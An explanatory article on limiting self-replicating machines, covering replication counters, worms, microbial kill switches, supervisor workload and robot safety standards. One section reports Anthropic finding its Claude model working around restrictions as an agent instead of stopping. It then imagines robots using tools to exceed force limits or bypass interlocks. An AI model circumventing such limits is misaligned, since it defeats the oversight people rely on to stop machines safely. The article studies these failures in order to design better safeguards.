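Ellery based a replication counter on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. Human cells lose about 50 to 200 DNA letters from these caps each time they divide, and usually stop dividing after about 50 divisions. In Ellery's design, a row of blank memory cells precedes the machine's instructions. The machine physically removes one memory cell before it copies itself, and its offspring receive the same shortened row. When no blank cells remain, neither parent nor offspring can make more copies. Ellery considers removing a physical cell more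 robust than changing a number in software.

In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery describes a simpler method in which the copier skips the cell where it starts, so each new row is one cell shorter. This alone would limit the number of generations but not the number of copies the original machine could make. To limit those copies, the parent's row has to shorten too, as the 2022 paper specifies.

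For example, suppose the first machine has three cells, and every machine that can still copy makes one copy per cycle. After the first cycle, there are two machines with two cells each. After the second, there are four with one cell each. After the third, there are eight with none, so copying stops.

Now suppose that one of the two machines fails to remove a cell in the second cycle. The result depends on whether this happens once, keeps happening in that machine, or also happens in all its descendants:

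| Cycle | Every counter works | One machine misses once | One machine's counter stays stuck | Its descendants inherit the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 516 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 76 | 524,292 |

If a counter misses one count, copying stops one cycle late and produces four extra machines. If one machine's counter stays stuck but its copies have working counters, the total rises by four per cycle. If the descendants inherit the fault, they keep doubling until something else stops them. A fault in the shared instructions is therefore much more dangerous than a broken counter in one machine.

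Ellery's design is more complicated because each machine makes two copies per generation. The machine removes only one cell for both copies, so a second counter, such as a toggle switch, has to stop it after the second copy. If this switch fails, the machine can keep copying without losing more cells, which Ellery compares to cancer. The enzyme telomerase, which rebuilds telomeres, is active in 85 to 90 percent of human tumours. Another 10 to 15 percent of cancers maintain their telomeres in a different way, which suggests that designers should check for several ways a counter could be bypassed.

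Ellery chose two copies because this would produce about 1.5 million machines in 13 generations, while making one copy at a time would take 20 or 21. But if a machine builds its two copies one after the other, and the first waits for the second before starting its own copies, 13 generations take as long as 26 single copies. The one-copy design would then be faster, and it wouldn't need the second counter.

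The length of the row matters even if every counter works. With two copies per generation, 13 cells allow about 1.6 million machines, while 24 cells allow about 282 billion. (Ellery gives 424 billion for 24 generations, a total that counts surviving machines more than once.)

As a last layer, Ellery proposes a stored computer virus that activates when a machine begins a third copy in the same generation. The virus would alter the neural networks that the machine prints for its copies so that each network outputs its own settings, which makes it much worse at other tasks. Setting all the connections to zero might not be enough, since tiny metal whiskers could grow between them and restore some of the circuits. The virus needs a separate sensor to detect the third copy, because it will not activate if it relies on the same toggle switch that has failed.

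### What the Foresight Guidelines forbid

The Foresight Guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Besides the safeguards described above, they recommend that replicating systems leave audit trails and that developers who comply get cheaper insurance. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter of the guidelines in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be slightly too cautious but could be relaxed with experience, as the rules for genetic engineering were.

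Their first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". A lunar factory would be useful because it could replicate on the open surface of the Moon, which is such an environment.

The conflict is partly about what the rule is meant to protect. The Guidelines were written for molecular machines, and the main fear was that these would consume living things. The Moon has none. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. A lunar factory could meet this definition if its safeguards against evolution worked.

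Vitamin parts could also bring the factory into line with the Guidelines. A machine that needs salt from Earth cannot replicate using only what is available on the Moon. But every improvement that lets it make more of its own parts brings it closer to the unaided replication that the Guidelines forbid.

### Should anyone build replicators?

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up the most dangerous technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity. According to an excerpt published by IATP, a policy institute, he saw this "relinquishment", or limiting development, as the only realistic alternative. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-replicating machine can become many. Joy also feared that individuals or small groups could use these technologies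 without large facilities or rare materials.

Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban would fail and would mainly delay responsible researchers who could develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who points out that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later hit London. This is weak evidence, because the British government could still have developed rockets. A stronger argument is that even a ban with 99.99 percent compliance would leave a few people building dangerous machines. That applies more to tiny machines made from common materials than to a 100-ton lunar factory, which would need large rockets that few organisations have.

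The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Merkle said that autonomous replicators able to work in a natural environment looked like "a fine thing to relinquish". In 2000, Freitas called for an international moratorium on replicators that forage for their own materials. In a 2004 abstract included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Phoenix and Drexler wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They differ from Joy mainly in wanting to allow safer forms of molecular manufacturing.

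Freitas and Merkle would confine replication to factories and send out only products that cannot copy themselves. A medical device, for example, would be smaller and simpler if it didn't have to carry equipment for making more devices. Drexler goes further, arguing that even the factories don't need self-replicating machines. His argument is strong on Earth, where people can supply a factory and ship its products. It is weaker on the Moon, where people want to multiply the factory itself. Freitas and Merkle concede that somebody could still build dangerous products that copy themselves.

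Ellery thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to give up such a productive technology, and would build replicators with several layers of limits. Ellery and Eiben compare their approach to a navy's air defences, in which each layer can stop an attack that gets past the previous one. Ellery also told Universe Today that uncontrolled machines could spread only as far as their resources allowed, and questioned how realistic the gray goo scenario was.

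For a lunar factory, the layered approach is most convincing if the machines still need heavy or complex parts from Earth. Accepting this dependence might sacrifice little, because NASA expected the last few percent of closure to be very expensive anyway. An interstellar probe could not wait for such deliveries, and a stop signal might take years to reach it. It would have to rely on built-in limits such as counters and error correction, and Ellery's comparison with cancer shows how those limits might fail.

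## What released computer worms and engineered microbes show

Computer programs and bacteria already copy themselves, and some have got past the limits their designers set. These cases are indirect evidence about robots, but people have tested the limits in practice, unlike those proposed for lunar factories.

### Worms built for tedious work

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe worms they built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where more than 100 computers often stood idle at night. One worm tested the network connections between pairs of computers. With 120 machines, the most they tried, there are 7,140 pairs, and starting such a test by hand would have been very awkward. Other worms drew animation frames or placed wake-up calls.

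Each copy of a worm, called a segment, ran on one computer. To add a segment, the worm contacted computers in turn until one replied that it was idle, then had that computer restart and load the program. If a segment stopped sending reports, the others replaced it. The worm could not take over a busy computer, and it contained no code for writing to a disk, so it could not damage anyone's files.

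One night the researchers left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of computers had crashed. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted and crashed every computer it reached. Since the worm was still short of segments, it kept trying new computers, some of them in locked rooms. The researchers had included an emergency stop, and they used a separate program to send a message across the network that shut down every segment. But 100 crashed computers remained around the building, and someone had to go to each one because the network could not restart them.

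A copying error that breaks the copy may therefore still do harm if the parent keeps making copies. A self-copying factory with this fault could use up its parts on machines that never work. Making the factory stop after a few failed copies would limit the waste. The emergency stop also depended on the segments being able to respond to it, which a different error might have prevented.

Worms could also grow too large when nothing was wrong with the program. If a cable fault separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each would treat the other as failed and add a replacement. Once the cable worked again, the worm would have four segments. Robots that replace missing teammates could also become too numerous this way. If ten robots split into two groups of five and lost radio contact, each group might build five replacements, for a total of 20.

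Shoch and Hupp made each worm segment shut down if it repeatedly failed to receive reports, since the fault was probably its own. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" that could shut down a worm that grew too large. After the initial tests, their worms ran without trouble, and one ran for over a month.

### A worm that repaired computers

Using one self-spreading program to clean up after another is an old idea. Shoch and Hupp mention Creeper, an early program that moved across the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. A later version also copied itself, and a program called Reaper found the copies and shut them down.

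In August 2003 the Welchia worm tried something similar without permission. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw as another worm, Blaster. It then deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer.

The US Navy had been testing that fix and was about to install it when Welchia reached its network. The worm slowed web services on 50,000 computers almost to a halt, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy captain quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) compared the effect to an unintentional denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system with traffic. According to IT World Canada, the Navy later said the network had not gone offline and the worm had affected only its unclassified part.

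Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes the overload to too many computers downloading the fix at once. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, the security company Symantec blamed the way the worm spread, and said the worm was also keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Both the downloads and the spreading could have contributed to the overload. The computer scientist Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's experience should end the case for "defensive worms".

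Welchia also removed itself if a computer's clock showed 2004. This limited how long the worm would last but did not prevent the overload in August.

So a repair that works on one machine can cause trouble when thousands carry it out together. The Xerox team had this problem on a smaller scale when 120 computers tried to reload their usual program from one server after a test. The team made each computer wait a random time before reloading. Self-repairing robots that share a parts store or charging station could also wait random times, and a central schedule could keep enough of them working.

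### The Morris worm's faulty limit

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that was supposed to spread without drawing attention. Before installing itself on a computer, it checked whether another copy was already there. Morris realised that administrators could keep the worm out by faking the presence of a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer, and copies accumulated until machines slowed down or crashed. By a common estimate, the worm infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

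A simplified calculation shows why one in seven was too many. Suppose each copy makes seven attempts an hour to enter computers that already have the worm. On average, one attempt succeeds, so the number of copies doubles every hour. A computer with one copy at midnight would have about 256 by eight in the morning. If the exception applied only one time in 700, the number would still grow, but by only 1 percent an hour, taking about 70 hours to double. Every new copy inherits the same defective limit, just as it would inherit a fault in a replication counter.

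### Kill switches and nutrient dependence

Biologists have measured how often limits on engineered microbes fail. One such limit is a kill switch, a toxin gene that turns on when the microbe leaves its intended surroundings or when someone adds a chemical. Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues built one for yeast (*Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, 2025). Camphor in the growth medium keeps the toxin gene off, so yeast that escapes into a place without camphor should poison itself.

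The other main safeguard is to make a microbe depend on a nutrient that people supply, much like a vitamin part for a machine. According to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, researchers first built a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* this way for safety in 1977, making it depend on two nutrients.

Making microbes depend on a natural nutrient is a weak safeguard because they may find it elsewhere. In two studies, bacteria got around this safeguard without needing a mutation. In *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (Gallagher, Patel and colleagues, 2015), bacteria engineered to need the vitamin biotin grew without added biotin in media based on blood or soil. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues, 2015), bacteria that needed a component of cell walls could grow in a medium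 containing the remains of other bacteria.

Mandell and colleagues therefore made *E. coli* depend on a synthetic nutrient. They redesigned enzymes that the bacterium needs to survive to work properly only if they contained biphenylalanine, an artificial amino acid. Without biphenylalanine, the remains of other bacteria did not keep these strains alive.

### Survivors in a trillion

The escape rate is the share of cells that still grow under conditions that should stop them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends a rate below 1 in 100 million. At exactly that rate, a population of a trillion would leave:

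1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000 survivors

*Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* points out that one millilitre of dense culture can contain 100 million cells, so a trillion bacteria can fit in only ten litres. If one cell in 100 million survived, a 100,000-litre industrial tank at the same density would leave 100 million survivors. Moe-Behrens, Davis and Haynes (2013), in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world*, calculate 1,000 survivors for a two-litre bottle, but at the density they give, the bottle would hold 200 billion cells and leave 2,000 survivors.

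Even a single surviving microbe may be enough to rebuild the population. If it divided every hour and had enough food, it would have a trillion descendants in about 40 hours. A population starting from 10,000 survivors would reach that number only about 13 hours sooner. The aim should therefore be to leave no survivors.

This table compares results for several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Source | Escape rate | Survivors per trillion cells |
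|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin system from 1987 | Moe-Behrens and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million |
| Yeast kill switch, two copies, industrial strain | Lamb and colleagues | 1 in 28,000 | 36 million |
| Yeast kill switch, two copies, laboratory strain | Lamb and colleagues | 1 in 120,000 | 8.3 million |
| One essential gene that needs synthetic chemicals | Gallagher and colleagues | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 million |
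| One natural nutrient | Mandell and colleagues | 1 in 111 million | 9,000 |
| Two natural nutrients | Mandell and colleagues | 1 in 114 million | 8,800 |
| Synthetic nutrient needed by two or three enzymes | Mandell and colleagues | No escapes found; test limit 1 in 450 billion | About 2 or fewer |
| Four layers of safeguards | Gallagher and colleagues | No escapes found; test limit 1 in 790 billion | About 1 or fewer |

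Newer safeguards are not always better. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports 18 bacterial strains with escape rates from 1.8 to 29 per million. Most of these rates were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower.

Gallagher and colleagues found no escapes among 790 billion cells of their four-layer strain, but this doesn't prove that the escape rate is zero. If the true rate were 4 in a trillion, a test of that size would have about a 4 percent chance of finding none.

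Measured escape rates also depend on where researchers test and for how long. In the laboratory, 5 cells per billion survived one kill switch that Moe-Behrens and colleagues list, while 100 per billion survived a similar one in tests with soil, seawater and rats. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* reports an escape rate below 1 in 10 billion in the laboratory but about 1 in 10 million after bacteria passed through mice. Some of the yeast that Lamb and colleagues tested began growing only after about 68 hours, so a one-day test would have missed that growth.

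In *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, Bisson (2025) doubts that anyone can guarantee an escape rate of zero and argues that the acceptable rate should depend on what the microbe does. A yeast that makes a toxic compound would be more worrying than one that makes extra nutrients. As of 2013, Moe-Behrens and colleagues knew of no biological accident traced to an engineered organism.

### Why broken kill switches spread

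A kill switch may leak a little toxin even when it is off, which makes cells with a working switch grow more slowly than cells with a broken one. Suppose one cell in a million has a broken switch and divides once an hour, while the toxin makes the others divide 5 percent less often. The cells with broken switches would make up half the population after about 17 days. If the toxin slowed division by 20 percent, this would take about four days. The safeguard can therefore be lost while the cells are still in the tank.

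Lamb and colleagues saw this happen quickly. In most yeast strains with a single copy of the switch, nearly every cell could grow without camphor by the time of the test, even though the strains had passed an earlier check. The researchers suspect that leaking toxin gave cells with a broken switch an advantage. A one-letter DNA change in the gene that controls the toxin was enough to disable the switch.

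Yeast with a complete switch on both chromosomes of a pair did much better, because if one switch broke, the other still worked. But in escaped cells with a mutated switch gene, both copies of the gene had the same mutation. These cells had most likely copied the broken version over the working one, which happens naturally when yeast repairs its DNA. A robot that restores its software from a backup could similarly overwrite the good file if it misidentified which one was damaged.

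Cells that depend on a nutrient are under less selection pressure to escape, because a cell that loses this dependence gains little while the nutrient is plentiful. Gallagher and colleagues grew several of their strains with the required chemicals for 110 generations, and the escape rates stayed about the same.

### Why independent safeguards work better

Two genetic safeguards, like the two supply controls proposed for a lunar machine, are much less likely to fail together if no single fault can disable both. Gallagher and colleagues gave bacteria two essential genes that worked only if people supplied certain chemicals. The escape rate did not improve, because the same protein held both genes off and a mutation in it switched both on. When they used a different control protein for each gene and added spare copies, the rate fell below 1 in 2 billion. Lamb and colleagues similarly found that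 a second toxin gene didn't help when both toxin genes had the same controller.

Mandell and colleagues chose two enzymes that no single amino acid substitution would rescue when biphenylalanine was missing. One enzyme could work with the natural amino acid leucine in its place but not with tryptophan, while the other could use tryptophan but not leucine.

Some cells still escaped through mutations outside the safeguard. The mutations disabled the system that breaks down badly folded proteins, so the cells kept defective enzymes that worked just well enough to keep them alive. These cells took nearly six hours to divide, and ordinary bacteria overtook them within eight hours despite starting with one-hundredth as many cells. The researchers then reduced the cells' ability to put natural amino acids where biphenylalanine belonged, and found no escapes in 14 days. Inspecting the safeguard alone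 would have missed these mutations. Three of the seven escaped yeast strains that Lamb and colleagues sequenced also had intact kill switches.

Safeguards also need to work quickly. In a one-litre flask, bacteria with three of Gallagher and colleagues' safeguards began to escape after 72 hours. The researchers think cells survived without growing, which gave them time to overcome the safeguards one by one. Another strain with three safeguards carried an enzyme that cuts up the cell's DNA, and its numbers fell below detectable levels within 12 hours.

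### How far the comparison applies to robots

A computer worm runs on computers that already exist, so making another copy takes almost no resources. Microbes get energy and materials from their surroundings. But robots need motors, chips and other parts that no robot yet makes for itself, so people would have much more time to notice robots multiplying and cut off their supplies. Robots left outdoors would also wear out. By contrast, Bisson describes a wine yeast that still lives in vineyards on several continents, although wineries largely stopped using it because of the smells it produced.

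Making bacteria dependent on natural nutrients failed to contain them because they fed on the remains of other bacteria. Similarly, a robot that could not make motors might take them from scrapped robots. Whoever controls a vitamin part (one the robots need but cannot make) would therefore have to control used parts as well as new ones.

Cells with broken kill switches spread when working switches put cells at a disadvantage. Similarly, a replication limit that slows a robot's ordinary work could give the owner a reason to remove it, even if the robot's instructions never mutate. A limit that doesn't interfere with normal use would be more likely to last.

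The comparison with worms is closest for the software in networked robots. A worm could spread through thousands of robots without building new ones, and could make them all stop or move at once. The Xerox researchers' emergency stop suggests keeping the stop separate from the software that might fail. A stop for robots would also have to bring each machine to a safe state, since a sudden loss of control is more dangerous in a moving arm than in an idle computer.

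Escape rates for microbes can't be used as estimates for robots. Bacterial DNA mutates in ways that digital instructions do not, while a robot's counter could fail because of a stuck switch. Robots are also much harder to test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 million copies takes about 300 million trials without a failure. A few millilitres of bacterial culture contain that many cells, but a factory making 10,000 robots a year would need 30,000 years to build that many. Engineers would have to test the counter's parts separately and simulate many copies, and these tests could still miss a fault that appears only in the complete machine.

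## How many machines a person can supervise

A human supervisor can catch faults that a machine's built-in safeguards miss, but only by noticing them in time. In experiments, one person has usually managed between one and twelve robots or drones. The number falls when several machines need help at the same time. A fleet that copied itself would need more supervisors with each generation.

### A formula for the limit

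Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate the most robots one person can handle by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one. If a robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help:

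10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots

While the first robot works, the person can help five others for 2 minutes each, then return to the first just as it needs attention.

The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots doing separate jobs. In a mixed fleet, each robot has to be able to work without help for as long as the person spends helping all the others. Suppose one of the six robots damages a leg, and its new gait works for only 3 minutes at a time without help. The other five still need 10 minutes of help in total, so the person can no longer keep up with all six.

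Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down can also lengthen its neglect time. This is usually not worthwhile if the robot has to get somewhere quickly, but it might suit a robot that has just repaired itself.

Six robots would keep the supervisor busy every minute. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people supervising several aircraft perform worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time or less than 40 percent. In the example, three robots would take up 50 percent of the supervisor's time, four 67 percent and five 83 percent, so three or four robots is more realistic than six.

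### What people managed in experiments

Crandall and colleagues first had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Steering with a joystick took almost constant attention. A robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while one that took a single instruction at a time had almost stopped making progress. Eight people then guided a real robot through a condemned building. The robot again performed better under neglect when it followed waypoints, although errors in estimating its position made them less effective than in simulation.

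In a third test, 24 people each managed three simulated robots. Measurements from single robots predicted the teams' speed well in simple surroundings. In complex surroundings, some teams finished faster than predicted because people ignored robots that had nothing nearby to collect. Ignoring robots works in a search, but an ignored robot in a factory could develop a fault.

The limit depends heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) estimated it at 2.3 robots per person in a search-and-rescue exercise when the robots could plan for themselves, and 1.7 when they couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

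Some newer robots need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a real robot on four tasks and found that it needed 21 to 45 seconds of help in 17 to 41 minutes of work. At that rate, ten robots would keep one person busy for 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, low enough for boredom to become a problem. This range is calculated from one robot's results, and several robots could still need help at once even if the average workload is low.

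*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four robots in parallel. Twenty tasks took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with 100 minutes when the person guided the robots one by one. The robots succeeded slightly less often, and the system waited 15 seconds on average for human input.

### How waiting reduces the number

Saephan and Sadler, at NASA, modelled a remote pilot making radio calls for 4 to 12 air taxis. They measured how long calls took in an earlier simulation with 12 licensed pilots, then ran 1,000 simulated half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft:

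| Aircraft | Time the pilot is busy | Average wait per call | Longest queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the average wait almost ten times as long. Real waits would probably be longer, because the model does not include the time a pilot needs to switch from one aircraft to another. In the earlier simulation, pilots responsible for 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four aircraft.

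Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. If each robot in the first example waits 3 minutes before anyone helps it, the limit falls by half:

10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 robots

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Including the time drones spent waiting for help lowered the estimate of how many drones a person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent. Most of the waiting (63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one) happened because the person had not noticed that a drone needed help, so faster interventions would not have removed those delays.

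### Growing fleets and simultaneous failures

If each person can supervise four machines, a fleet that triples in size needs three times as many supervisors. The table applies this to Ellery and Eiben's plan, in which each lunar machine makes two copies per generation. The last column assumes that only 100 supervisors are kept on duty. Each machine would then have to run much longer between 2-minute interventions, even if the supervisors never rested.

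| Generation | Machines | Supervisors on duty, at four machines each | Neglect time needed with only 100 supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | About 180 | 13 minutes |
| 9 | 19,683 | About 4,900 | 6.5 hours |
| 11 | 177,147 | About 44,000 | 2.5 days |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | About 400,000 | 22 days |

Covering one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. If each supervisor oversaw four machines at a time, a fleet that ran continuously would need slightly more supervisors than machines.

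Software can reduce the work per robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that the operator's effort need not grow as fast as the fleet if one command can direct many robots. A mistaken command then reaches all of them, as with broadcast control. The display also has to suit a larger fleet. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), the operator's tasks increased with the number of robots, and a list showing only the next four tasks became inefficient, especially when the operator had to postpone some.

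The formula also assumes that robots need help at different times, but a power cut or a lost radio link could stop a whole fleet at once. If all six robots in the first example stop together, the last one waits 10 minutes. This may be harmless if they are all in a safe state, but not if one is losing its grip on a heavy load.

A defect shared by many robots can also shorten neglect time. Suppose a bad update makes every robot stop after 3 minutes instead of 10. One person can then handle only two robots (3 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2.5), so a company with one supervisor for every six robots would need three times as many supervisors. Limiting how many robots receive an update at once would reduce the extra work for supervisors as well as the harm to the machines.

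Supervisors can share the work when only some robots fail. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that current deployments assign each robot its own operator or team. The study tested eight pairs of people and found that a shared display made them more aware of each other's work, and that being in the same room helped them manage their workload. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), which tested 20 people, software divided a nursing robot's failures between a local and a remote operator based on how well each had handled earlier failures. Neither method would free enough of the operators' time if every robot failed at once.

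### Attention, trust and false alarms

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter during the rest of a two-hour session. The result is relevant to someone watching reliable robots for an occasional fault, though most robot supervisors also have other tasks.

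Taking over from a machine is also slow. In a 2014 University of Leeds driving-simulator study, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Driving is a different task, but a robot supervisor who has been busy with another machine also has to work out what is happening before acting. An arm moving at 1 metre a second can reach someone 2 metres away in 2 seconds, so a supervisor cannot replace an interlock.

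People may trust a robot even after seeing it fail. When Georgia Tech researchers staged a fire emergency in 2016, all 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had just watched it navigate badly. But when people don't trust a robot, Olsen and Goodrich found, they step in sooner, which leaves them less time for other robots.

A computer's advice can also distract a supervisor. In one version of the drone experiment, a computer recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods. Cummings and Mitchell found that people spent so long improving the schedule that they overlooked drones needing help. In another version, the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds. The time drones spent waiting for the person still reduced the estimated number one person could supervise by 36 percent. Only three people used each version, so the differences between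 versions are uncertain.

The basic formula leaves out false alarms, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. If each robot in the first example also raises one false alarm per cycle that takes a minute to dismiss, the limit falls from six robots to four (10 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4.3).

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a robot has a fault in one of every 1,000 checks. A detector that catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A supervisor who did the same here would ignore about nine in ten alarms, including most of the real ones.

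### AI agents that worked around restrictions

A supervisor may also expect a robot to stop and ask for help when it reaches a limit. That is less certain if an AI model controls the robot. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, worked around a restriction instead of stopping while acting as an agent that could take actions on computers. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

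A similar model running a robot might also try to get around a restriction that kept it from finishing its task. For example, a robot that reached its force limit while clearing a jam might use a tool as a lever to apply more force. The Anthropic cases involved software rather than robots, and they are only examples, so they don't show how often this would happen.

A hard-wired interlock is harder to get around than a rule on a website. But a robot with hands might be able to hold down a gate switch, and a self-repairing robot might be able to bypass the wiring. Designers could put the safety circuits out of the robot's reach and exclude them from the repairs it can make.

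### Approval, interruption and audit

A person can approve each action beforehand, watch and interrupt when necessary, or audit the records afterwards. The experiments above did not compare these arrangements for restarts, repairs or copies, so the table gives a judgement based on their results:

| Decision | Approve each action | Watch and interrupt | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a jam | Best where people can enter | Reasonable where nobody can enter | Helps to find repeated jams |
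| Accept a self-repair | Best for new or altered parts | Useful during slow test movements | Often enough for identical parts with automatic checks |
| Start a new copy | Best in all cases | Weak if copying continues when nobody responds | Too late to prevent growth |

Approving restarts need not take much time. If 100 robots each jam three times a day and each approval takes 2 minutes, approvals take 10 hours of work a day in total. The supervisor would still have to confirm that everyone had left the area. Robots can also damage themselves while a person is controlling them. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator carried out 20 manual trials and one failed, apparently because the robot hit itself. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 25 percent.

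A supervisor needs more evidence to approve a self-repair, such as the weight of a new gripper and the measured stopping distance. A supervisor who sees hundreds of routine battery swaps may start approving everything without reading it. Requiring approval only for repairs that change the tested machine would reduce this risk. The company could also occasionally submit a repair record with a deliberate fault and check whether the supervisor rejects it.

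Audits can miss problems or find them late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of its models' activity. The search left out some relevant records, and in August the company found an incident from January among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious. If a robot had fitted a weak brake in January, a similar delay would have left the brake in use for about seven months.

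The delay matters even more when machines copy themselves. If every machine made one copy a month, a single machine could become 4,096 before an annual audit. Requiring a person to approve each copy would prevent this. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each decision can approve at most 24 copies in an eight-hour day, however fast the machines could multiply.

This limit works only if copying cannot start until the supervisor approves it. With a 30-second veto like the one in the drone experiment, the copy would go ahead if the supervisor looked away. An approval that releases a vitamin part would be harder for software to bypass than a message on a screen.

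## Standards and law for machines that change or copy themselves

Safety rules are generally written for machines that companies build and people repair. They apply only indirectly to robots that repair themselves, and no binding rule appears to specifically address physical self-replication. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating machines that change their own behaviour, but its new requirements don't apply until January 2027.

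### Lockout without a repair worker

OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) introduced the US lockout rule, which took effect in January 1990. The rule covers only servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could harm employees. It therefore has little bearing on a robot that changes its own gripper in an empty cell, but it applies when the repair fails and a technician has to go in.

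The rule also affects how companies design robots. ISHN's *OSHA Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) standard* lists the main duties, which include making sure that new or overhauled equipment can accept a lock. For a robot that swaps its own batteries, the lock would have to cover all of them. If stored energy could build up again during the work, as it could in a robot that recharges itself, the technician must keep checking that the machine is still isolated.

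OSHA's lockout rule requires devices that physically isolate a machine from its energy source, and does not accept push buttons or other control circuits instead. According to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, OSHA has recognised that newer control circuits may be at least as safe. Allowing them would help when a robot needs power to hold a load or keep its balance. But a robot that can rewire or reprogram itself might also change the control circuit, so the case for a physical lock, which a technician can see, is stronger for self-repairing robots than for ordinary ones.

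### The 2025 robot standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only a verified and validated application, meaning the robot's intended task and use, can count as collaborative.

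A self-repairing robot that fits a different gripper may have changed the application, even if the arm is the same. A new annex describes how to check safety measures, for example by visual inspection, practical tests and measurement. The integrator, the company that combines the arm, tool and safeguards, normally arranges these checks. A robot that changes its own tool does part of the integrator's work but cannot take legal responsibility for the result.

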